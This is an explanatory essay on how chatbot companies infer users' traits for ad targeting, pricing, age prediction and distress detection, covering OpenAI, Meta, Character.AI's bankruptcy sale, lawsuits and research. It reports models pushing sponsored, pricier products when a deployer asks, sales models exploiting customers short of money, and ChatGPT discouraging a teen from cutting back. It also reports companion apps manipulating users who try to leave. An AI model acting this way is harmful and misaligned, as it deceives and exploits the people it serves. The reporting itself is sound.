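OpenAI has already loosened its limits on ChatGPT ads once. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Search Engine Journal reports that in April OpenAI lifted its default block on ads near medical, legal and financial advice, but kept the ban for conversations about personal or mental health. Presumably, an ad could now appear near a general question about statins, but should not appear near a question about the user's own heart condition.

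Limits on where ads appear don't necessarily limit what the company uses to choose them. OpenAI's help page bars ads next to a conversation about depression, but it doesn't expressly bar the system from using that conversation a week later to choose an ad beside a recipe.

### Meta's use of AI chats

In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025), Meta announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI assistant to personalise ads and other content in most regions. It promised not to use conversations about certain topics to show ads. According to MacRumors (2025), these topics include health, sexual orientation, political views, and racial or ethnic origin.

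Meta combines data only across accounts that a user has linked in its Accounts Center. If someone hasn't linked their WhatsApp account, their AI chats there don't affect the ads they see on Meta's other products. Users can ask to see fewer ads on a topic or block an advertiser, but they can't opt out of having their AI chats used for ad targeting. According to MacRumors, the only way to avoid it is not to use the assistant.

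Excluding a topic doesn't necessarily stop an ad system from targeting a related trait. Zaman and Garimella found that models can infer traits that users never state. An ad system could therefore learn to show products for diabetics to people who ask about sugar-free baking and comfortable shoes, without using any conversation about health, though nobody has shown that Meta's system does this. In EPIC's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to suspend Meta's chatbot advertising entirely, arguing that it conflicts with the agency's 2020 order against Facebook.

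### Sponsored recommendations inside answers

An ad below an answer is at least visible as an ad, but a promotional recommendation inside the answer benefits from whatever trust the user has in the assistant. Experiments suggest that most models will make such recommendations if the business deploying them asks.

The main evidence comes from a study of 23 leading models and its replication, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). In the original study, a mild instruction to favour a sponsor made most models recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The replication used ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. Its central estimate was close to the original's.

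The paper also tested how users can counter sponsored recommendations. The best defence was a request of about thirty tokens to set out the options in a table. This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in the open-source models and to zero in the two OpenAI models. So the models could compare the flights fairly when the format called for it. But a user has to suspect a problem before making this request.

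*LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing ads in answers by asking people which they prefer, cites a 2025 study in which users often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's replies. They sometimes preferred replies with undisclosed ads. This preference is a poor defence of hiding ads, because a company that trained its model on user ratings could end up rewarding it for hiding the sponsor. Hidden promotion can also be very effective, as it was in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books.

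Techniques for inserting ads into chatbot answers are well advanced. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes a way to follow a user's intent as it shifts during a conversation and insert matching ads, which the paper argues companies must mark clearly. *LLMAdBench* describes another system, PILA, that rewrites a finished answer to include the sponsor without changing the original model. With such a tool, a company could truthfully claim that advertisers have no influence on its chat model, even though users would read answers rewritten to include sponsors. OpenAI's promise is broader because it covers the answers themselves.

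### Why keeping profiles from advertisers isn't enough

A company can profit from a customer's inferred profile without receiving it. Suppose a mattress company sponsors a sales assistant, and a customer mentions that she has slept badly since her divorce. The model infers that she is lonely and tired and won't shop around, so it tells her that the discount ends tonight. The company sees only the sale, so this doesn't break a promise not to share personal data with advertisers. The same model forms the profile and uses it.

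OpenAI is now testing Sponsored Agents, which have this structure and which people can chat with after clicking an ad (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*, September 2026). According to a Korean news report, *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로* (최, 2026), OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from both ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chat.

That separation protects customers because the sales assistant starts without the stored profile, but the assistant can still build a latent one from what the customer tells it. When Jiang and colleagues gave models a hidden sales goal, one sentence about money changed the tactics of most of them. There is no evidence that Sponsored Agents behave this way, and OpenAI's general rules forbid manipulation.

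Ordinary ads raise a weaker version of the problem. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" that describe the conversations in which their product is relevant, and OpenAI finds the matching users. A lender doesn't need to know who is worried about debt if OpenAI can show those people its ad, but it may still learn something about them when they click. Advertisers can add tracking codes to their links, so with a separate link for each campaign they could see which ad a visitor clicked and look up the hints they wrote for it. OpenAI's restrictions on placement and narrow targeting should limit this, and a hint doesn't guarantee that the visitor's conversation matched it.

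A useful promise would therefore also cover behaviour, for example that a model selling on a company's behalf won't press harder, or offer less, when a customer seems desperate. Users can't check this. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a similar point about answer independence, which is that people without access to a model's training can't tell whether it quietly favours a product.

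### Individual prices

A seller who knows the most that each customer would pay can charge each of them that amount. Suppose a hotel has two rooms that would otherwise stay empty, and one guest would pay up to $60 and the other up to $100. If the hotel charges both the same price, it earns the most at $60, which brings in $120, because at $100 the first guest would leave and it would earn only $100. Charging one guest $60 and the other $100 brings in $160. If the hotel is unsure which of the two limits a guest has, charging $100 makes sense only if it is more than 60% sure the guest would pay that much.

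Chats could be very useful for guessing how much someone will pay, because people discuss their budgets and deadlines in them. Someone who has asked an assistant to help write a eulogy for Thursday will probably pay a lot for a flight on Wednesday. However, there seems to be no documented case of a chatbot company using conversations to set prices.

A New York law would already apply to some uses of inferred profiles. Since November 2025, the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required most businesses that set prices using an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Each violation can cost up to $1,000. Customers can't learn from the notice which data the seller used, or whether the data raised or lowered their price.

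A chatbot can also produce the effect of individual pricing without changing any price. In Jiang and colleagues' study, a model recommended that a customer short of money take a voucher worth $270 less than the refund. New York's notice requirement probably wouldn't apply, because no price has changed.

### Longer use

Each message from a subscriber who pays a flat fee costs the company a little more, whereas a message from a user who sees ads may bring in more than it costs. OpenAI explicitly ties messages to ads on its free plan, where people who turn ads off get fewer messages a day. Longer use also adds to the stored profile and may make subscribers less likely to cancel.

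A model trying to keep a particular person talking would need a latent profile of what holds their attention, and training that rewarded long conversations could teach it to form one. OpenAI promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Some companion apps try to stop people from leaving, but that isn't evidence that they tailor the attempt to each user. Not every engagement reward lengthens conversations. Models that Meta trained to earn heart reactions learned to say goodbye more often.

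### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, including some that present themselves as therapists or doctors. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell its assets, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for an independent privacy expert to advise the court on any sale of user data. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer.

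The first bidder for the app and its data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that its backers had set it up one day before Character.AI selected it. The judge made Character.AI reveal that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without further consent from users. The contract also put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

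In late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their case from a press release by California's attorney general. The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. It linked each chat to a user's profile and included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. By the end of the month, the court had ordered the appointment of a privacy expert, according to North Carolina's attorney general, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

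Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid at over $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of it is cash. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will keep the service running and will receive adults' accounts and chat histories, but no data from under-18 accounts. The sale and its terms are not yet final, because the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

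The bid works out to roughly $1.70 for each American account that doesn't belong to a minor. It also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, so the buyer must value the chats at less than that. People's most private conversations may be worth very little to a buyer, but the harm to users from misuse doesn't depend on the price.

The risk scores are the most awkward part of the package because a company creates them to protect people, but a list of users flagged as at risk would also be useful to someone looking for easy targets. Deleting the scores would give only limited protection, since a buyer could run a language model over the chats and infer new ones. Although the latent profile disappears when a conversation ends, anyone who keeps the text can recreate something like it.

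### What holds companies back

Companies have good reasons not to exploit profiles as fully as they could, and one is that they also earn money from subscriptions. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads in ChatGPT were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August 2026, when the service had more than a billion weekly users. That is at most about $1 a year per user, although many users saw no ads. A Go subscriber in the US pays $96 a year, so a scandal that drove away a few subscribers could cost more than a slightly better-targeted ad would earn. This could change, since PPC Land reports an internal target of $11 billion a year from advertising after 2026.

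Concern for reputation can also restrain companies, but only in conduct that people can see. Users can object to a labelled ad, but they may mistake a sales pitch that adapts to their mood for good service. Anthropic advertised Claude's lack of ads in Super Bowl commercials. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported that the first weeks of ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, warned that commercial pressure would gradually push the company deeper into advertising.

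Relevant offers are also useful to the people who get them. Someone planning a dinner may be glad to see an ad for grocery delivery, and a small firm with a good product may reach customers who would never have heard of it. The University of Sydney (2026) published a warning that ads beside private advice are likely to be more influential than the same ads in a public feed, but the warning rests on argument rather than experiment. Ads also pay for free access, but people who can't afford a subscription must choose between seeing ads and getting fewer messages, so commercial targeting falls mainly on users with less money to lose.

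## Guessing which users are minors

Chatbot companies infer age more openly than any other attribute, and they do it mainly to protect people. A model should refuse sexual roleplay with a 14-year-old, for example. But a 14-year-old can enter any birth year when signing up, so a company that wants to treat teenagers differently has to check everyone's age or guess.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a system to guess which users are minors. A month earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, had sued the company. According to 404 Media, they alleged that ChatGPT had helped him draft a suicide note and urged him not to talk to adults. OpenAI began rolling out the system in January 2026.

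### How OpenAI predicts age

The system is a product classifier. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, and the company's announcements describe these steps:

1. The user gives an age at sign-up. Anyone who says they are 13 to 17 gets the teen version of ChatGPT.
2. For other accounts, a model estimates whether the user is under 18. OpenAI lists its signals as the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. The help page adds the general topics of conversation.
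3. If the estimate is under 18, the account moves to the teen version, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. In its original plan, OpenAI said it would also do this when it wasn't confident or had incomplete information.
4. The user gets an e-mail and a prompt to verify their age. An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

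The estimate can change over time, so an adult may suddenly land in the teen version after using the ordinary one for months.

This appeal process helps adults who were wrongly given the teen version, but a 15-year-old who was wrongly given the adult version usually has no reason to appeal. If OpenAI wrongly moves a teenager's account to adult status, a parent can't verify the teenager's age for them. OpenAI advises parents to talk to the teenager about doing it, so the teenager would have to volunteer for more restrictions.

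### What a guess changes

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the teen version of ChatGPT that the company launched on 18 August. This version limits graphic and sexual content, and the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. When a teenager seems to want a quick answer to their homework, ChatGPT suggests Study Mode, which guides them through the problem with questions. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations.

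YouTube started a similar crackdown on accounts without a verified age in 2025, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026). A wrong age could also matter in Character.AI's planned sale, which would exclude data from under-18 accounts but presumably not the chats of a teenager recorded as an adult.

### Why a fairly accurate system still makes many mistakes

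As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has a million users, 10% of whom are minors. Its classifier catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as under 18 | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| Treated as adults | 10,000 | 855,000 |

The classifier misses 10,000 minors, and a third of the 135,000 people it flags are adults. If only 2% of users were minors, the same classifier would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. With a billion users and 10% minors, it would miss 10 million minors and restrict 45 million adults.

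A well-set system can still wrongly flag many adults. The break-even rule for tailored answers applies here too. If protecting a minor does nine times as much good as restricting an adult does harm, the company should flag anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. Some of the people it flags will then be almost 90% likely to be adults. A company that gives more weight to the harm to adults will set a higher threshold and miss more minors.

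OpenAI's system has one measured error rate. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would miss 12,000 minors in the example. The stakes were unusually high because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode", which its council of mental health experts unanimously opposed. OpenAI then delayed it.

There seems to be no public figure for how many adults the system wrongly flags, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from some of them. Without that figure, the 12% is hard to judge, because a company can miss fewer minors by flagging more adults.

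### When ChatGPT recognises a child but the classifier doesn't

The main independent test is *ChatGPT for Teens*, by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19, then wrote as young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. The prompts were about locker combinations, starting puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents, and some stated that the user was 13.

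None of the accounts moved to the teen version. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was a minor and even gave the correct age, but the testers saw no extra safeguards. The chat model therefore had the age, but the classifier that controls the protections had not acted on it. A parent who saw such a reply might reasonably assume that the protections were on.

The test covered only a few accounts for a week, so it does not give an error rate. OpenAI's system may need longer, and the testers were adults whose habits may have looked adult in other ways. But the result seems inconsistent with a policy of assuming that users are minors when information is incomplete, since a week-old account offers little information. The adult age given at sign-up may have strongly influenced the result.

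On launch day, Common Sense Media researchers Torney and Radesky had asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in. Signals such as account age aren't available for these users.

### Why formal writing can make a teenager look older

Replacing the classifier with the chat model's own judgement would cause other errors. In the study by Lee, six models received three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and had to match them to a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old wrote about wanting ice hockey season tickets.

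Claude Fable 5 correctly matched the teenager's answer in 33 of 36 trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 20 of 40 and DeepSeek V4 in 4 of 42. Having only three ages to choose from made the task much easier. When the models had to estimate the writer's age without options, Fable 5 came close in only 26% of trials and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 33%, while three models never came close.

A little context could also mislead a model. When Lee described the answers as coming from a community-college biology final, Fable 5's accuracy across all three answers fell from 94% to 69%. The model may have used the setting as evidence of the writers' ages.

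The models' confidence is also a problem, because treating uncertain cases as minors works only if the system is unsure about the users it is likely to misjudge. DeepSeek V4 reported 88% confidence on average but got only 23% of its matches right. Three of the other models tended to be more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. A system could therefore be confident that a teenager who writes formally is an adult, and give them the adult version instead of the cautious default.

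Lee chose these texts because they contradict stereotypes about age, and three answers are too few to estimate how often models misjudge teenagers in general. The study also tested chat models on single pieces of writing, whereas OpenAI's classifier can use weeks of activity. The study is better evidence about which teenagers a system might miss than about how many it might miss.

### How well the teen version works

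A correct guess protects a teenager only if the teen version behaves differently. Common Sense Media ran about 2,000 prompts before the August launch and about 2,000 after it, mostly on accounts registered to teenagers, and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every direct request for romantic or sexual roleplay before and after the launch, and the testers found no ads on the free accounts of 13-year-olds. But when a tester wrote "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as if it were their partner. It also told a teenager whose friends were worried about how much they used it, "You don't have to stop talking to me", which was exactly the same reply it had given before the launch.

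The homework features were easy to avoid. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder about it in 91% of trials but still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them. When a parent had scheduled Study Mode, the teenager could leave it by deleting "@study" from the start of a message. The testers also found gaps in crisis responses and alerts to parents.

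ChatGPT showed no detectable difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and those registered to 17-year-olds. The teen version therefore seems to depend only on whether the user is a minor, although 13- and 17-year-olds need different advice about dating or driving.

Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the launch may not explain every difference in the comparison. This uncertainty matters less for the overall rating, which depends on how ChatGPT behaved after the launch.

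### The lawsuits

Several states want courts to decide whether OpenAI has done enough. Florida sued in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Oregon sued in November. California also sued that month, but *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a suit about a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, not about minors.

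According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation in the eight October complaints is that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they weren't. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent or appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. A proposed class action, filed a day earlier on behalf of a mother and her two children, also concerns children's data.

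OpenAI has responded that no system is perfect and that it has built protections for teenagers, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The courts have yet to judge the allegations. Better age inference would address the one about checking ages, but it would also require closer analysis of what children do.

Florida's complaint depends on what OpenAI knows. Under COPPA, the US children's privacy law, a company with "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13 must get a parent's consent before collecting personal data. According to PPC Land, Florida argues that OpenAI has this knowledge because the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification. This inference is strange on its own, since a company that doesn't check ages knows less about each user. Florida's case is stronger if knowing that many children use a product counts as actual knowledge, even without knowing which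 users they are.

Other chatbot companies face similar pressure. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes a suit accusing Character.AI of misleading parents and minors by presenting its service as safe and suitable for minors. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's parent company, to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and enforce their age limits. The agency can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law, but the answers could lead to enforcement.

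### What a company knows about a user's age

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, systems that can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation. Some of its requirements apply to all users. For example, operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human.

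Other duties apply only to a user the operator "knows is a minor", according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The operator must tell these users that they are talking to AI and, during long conversations, remind them every three hours to take a break, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

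Whether an operator "knows" is clear when a user has entered an age of 15 at sign-up. It is much less clear in these cases:

- A classifier gives an account a 70% chance of belonging to a minor. That is a guess, but a company that already restricts the account because of it would struggle to argue that it knew nothing.
- A user tells the chatbot that they are 13, and the chatbot repeats it back. The company's computers have processed the statement, though perhaps no employee has seen it.
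- The model's latent profile contains the user's probable age, but neither the user nor the model ever mentions it. The company could find the estimate with a probe, but may never have looked.

Taken alone, this wording gives companies a reason not to infer age, because a company that doesn't will know of fewer minors. It neither forbids inference nor expressly requires it. The states' lawsuits give companies a reason to check, because they allege that failing to do so is misconduct. For a company as prominent as OpenAI, the risk of being sued probably outweighs the benefit of not knowing. A small companion app that expects little attention from regulators may choose not to check.

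Lawmakers could remove this incentive by extending the duties to users who a company *should have known* were minors. But companies would then have to analyse everyone's behaviour or check everyone's age to be safe. New duties towards minors raise the same problem. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that laws signed in September include limits on chatbot sessions. To apply such limits only to children, a company has to decide who is a child.

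The age cutoff a company chooses can also affect what it learns. OpenAI's published description covers only whether a user is over or under 18. A system like that needn't estimate whether a child is under 13, the estimate that matters most under COPPA. OpenAI's terms don't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but a 12-year-old whom the system correctly flags as a minor could end up in the version for teenagers.

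### Protection, privacy and alternatives to guessing

The strongest argument for inferring age is that teenagers will use chatbots anyway. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that teenagers without a safe version would turn to less safe ones. Guessing also spares most adults an ID check, which matters to people who have no accepted document or don't want to link their identity to private conversations.

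Some of the burden falls on adults, who gain nothing from the system. OpenAI analyses when they are active and what they talk about to find minors among its users, and adults it mistakes for minors must accept a teenager's restrictions or send a selfie or ID to another company. This may be more than a small inconvenience for an adult novelist who works on a violent scene late at night.

Labelling accounts by age also creates a list of probable children. Like Character.AI's risk scores, the list could help someone find easy targets, especially if linked chats revealed which children were lonely or fighting with their parents. This risk remains even after Persona deletes selfies and IDs, because OpenAI has to keep the age category to apply the right settings. OpenAI could reduce the risk by storing the category separately from conversations and excluding it from any sale or advertising system.

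Common Sense Media wants companies to treat every user as a minor until the user proves otherwise. In the invented example, this would protect the 10,000 minors the classifier missed, except any who cheated the age check. But all 900,000 adults would have to verify their age to get the full version, compared with 45,000 under the guessing system. The company would no longer need to infer anyone's age from their behaviour, but it or its contractor would handle far more selfies and IDs.

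Some safeguards don't require companies to know anyone's age. A company could give everyone break reminders and stop its chatbot from implying that it has feelings, with little loss to most adults. It would then need to guess ages only for restrictions that adults have good reason to reject, such as limits on sexual or violent fiction.

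## Detecting distress and loneliness

A model may infer that a user is lonely or in danger even if they haven't asked for help, for example when they write at two in the morning that nobody would notice if they stopped turning up. An assistant could respond by suggesting that they contact a friend or a crisis line, while a companion app could respond to the same inference by telling them that nobody else understands them.

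### How ChatGPT handles signs of distress

OpenAI has described several ways in which ChatGPT responds to distress, some much more intrusive than others:

- The chat model changes its reply. OpenAI trains it to recognise distress, calm the conversation, refuse to give instructions for self-harm and point to a local crisis line.
- The product switches to another model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.
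- The product keeps a note for later conversations.
- Another person gets an alert.

The change of reply relies on the model's latent profile, the switch relies on a product classifier, and the notes are a small stored profile. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls the notes safety summaries and says they cover risks that emerge across several chats. For example, a user might say on Monday that they want to die, then on Thursday ask a question that would look harmless by itself. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

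In tests across several conversations, these changes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 20% to about 28%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes.

Parents with linked accounts get these alerts, and since May 2026 adults have been able to choose someone to receive them too. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process:

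1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring finds a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person, and suggests ways for the user to contact them first.
3. Trained staff review the situation, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, without any of the chat.

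The loneliest users may have nobody to nominate.

### How many users show signs of distress

The main public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). When OpenAI published them, Platformer calculated from them that 1.2 million of 800 million users showed signs of suicidal planning each week. The table applies the same percentages to a billion users. It also shows how often GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules in difficult test conversations before and after an update in October 2025.

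| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per billion users | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million | 77% | 91% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million | 50% | 97% |

Some people fall into more than one group. The percentages also depend on a detection system that, as OpenAI acknowledges, has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If the system catches a share *s* of the people at risk and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then

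share flagged = *s* × true share + *f* × (1 − true share).

If OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users flagged, *s* is 90% and *f* is one in a thousand, then the true share would be about 0.06%, and two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI hasn't published *s* or *f*. The figure also leaves out anyone who is suicidal but doesn't mention it to ChatGPT.

The test scores come from an automated grader and from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong, so they don't describe ordinary use. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, judging that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, while random yes-or-no ratings would agree on about half. The 92% score therefore measures compliance with OpenAI's rules, and it is more precise than experts' agreement on what makes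 a good reply.

### What OpenAI allegedly detected in Raine v. OpenAI

Detecting distress only helps if it leads to a response. Adam Raine died at 16 in April 2025, and a central allegation in the lawsuit by his parents, Matthew and Maria, is that his distress was detected but nothing followed from it.

Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for risk, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted books.

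OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in its reply to the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it. That doesn't contradict the allegation about the flags, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help while the company does nothing else.

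If the allegations are right, the relevant information was split among the classifier's scores, the stored memory of Adam's age, and the chat model's conversation with him. The complaint argues that OpenAI could have combined such evidence by analysing whole conversations. This is a claim about what OpenAI could detect, which is weaker than a record of what it did detect. The complaint also alleges that the moderation system gave the last photograph Adam sent a self-harm score of 0%, despite months of earlier warning signs. A system that judges each message separately can easily make such mistakes, which OpenAI's later safety summaries are meant to reduce.

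The complaint cites OpenAI documentation that puts the moderation system's accuracy at up to 99.8%. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be correct for about 99.95% of messages.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in OpenAI's own tests when each test was a single question, but 73.5% when the tests were whole conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its newest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

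More families have sued since. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits against OpenAI in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### New York's duty to detect

New York was the first US state to require safeguards of this kind, under a law that took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars anyone from operating an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm that a user expresses. When the companion detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service.

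*New York Senate Bill S3008C* also requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators need to give the opening notice only once a day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

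The duty to detect covers what users express. It doesn't clearly cover a model's guess, based on a flat tone and late-night messages, that a user is at risk, and it doesn't cover loneliness. An operator could therefore comply while its chatbot exploits a lonely user who never mentions self-harm.

### False alarms and unwanted help

A duty to detect gives companies a reason to flag more people. But false alarms are an even bigger problem here than in age prediction, because far fewer users are suicidal than under 18. If 0.15% of users are at risk, and a hypothetical classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, only about 12% of the people it flags would be at risk. Those wrongly flagged would probably include novelists, nurses and bereaved people, who may write about suicide often.

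Whether 12% is good enough depends on how the company responds. Showing a crisis-line number by mistake irritates a user only for a moment, so a company can reasonably show one to someone with a 2% chance of being at risk. A message to the user's sister could cause panic or reveal something private, so it needs stronger evidence. OpenAI's decision to have people check these alerts should reduce mistakes, but it also lets a stranger learn about a very private situation. Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert quoted in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, doubts that AI understands distress well enough to respond properly and warns that human moderation raises privacy concerns.

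Even a correct alarm can lead to help that the user doesn't want. Trusted Contact handles this fairly well for adults, since users agree to it in advance, choose who receives the alerts and can remove that person at any time. Alerts about teenagers go to a parent, who may be the reason for the distress. A teenager who expects an alert might also stop confiding in the chatbot and not turn to anyone else.

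Calling the police is the most intrusive option. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that in 2025 OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Under that policy, someone in immediate danger who has no trusted contact may get only an on-screen message.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

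Companion apps often earn more when people stay longer, so they have a reason to use emotional cues to keep users there. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving.

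The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a polite farewell or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was among the apps' manipulative replies and how long people in the experiment stayed. Some of the apps' replies used more than one tactic.

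| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | – | 16 seconds |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 63 seconds |

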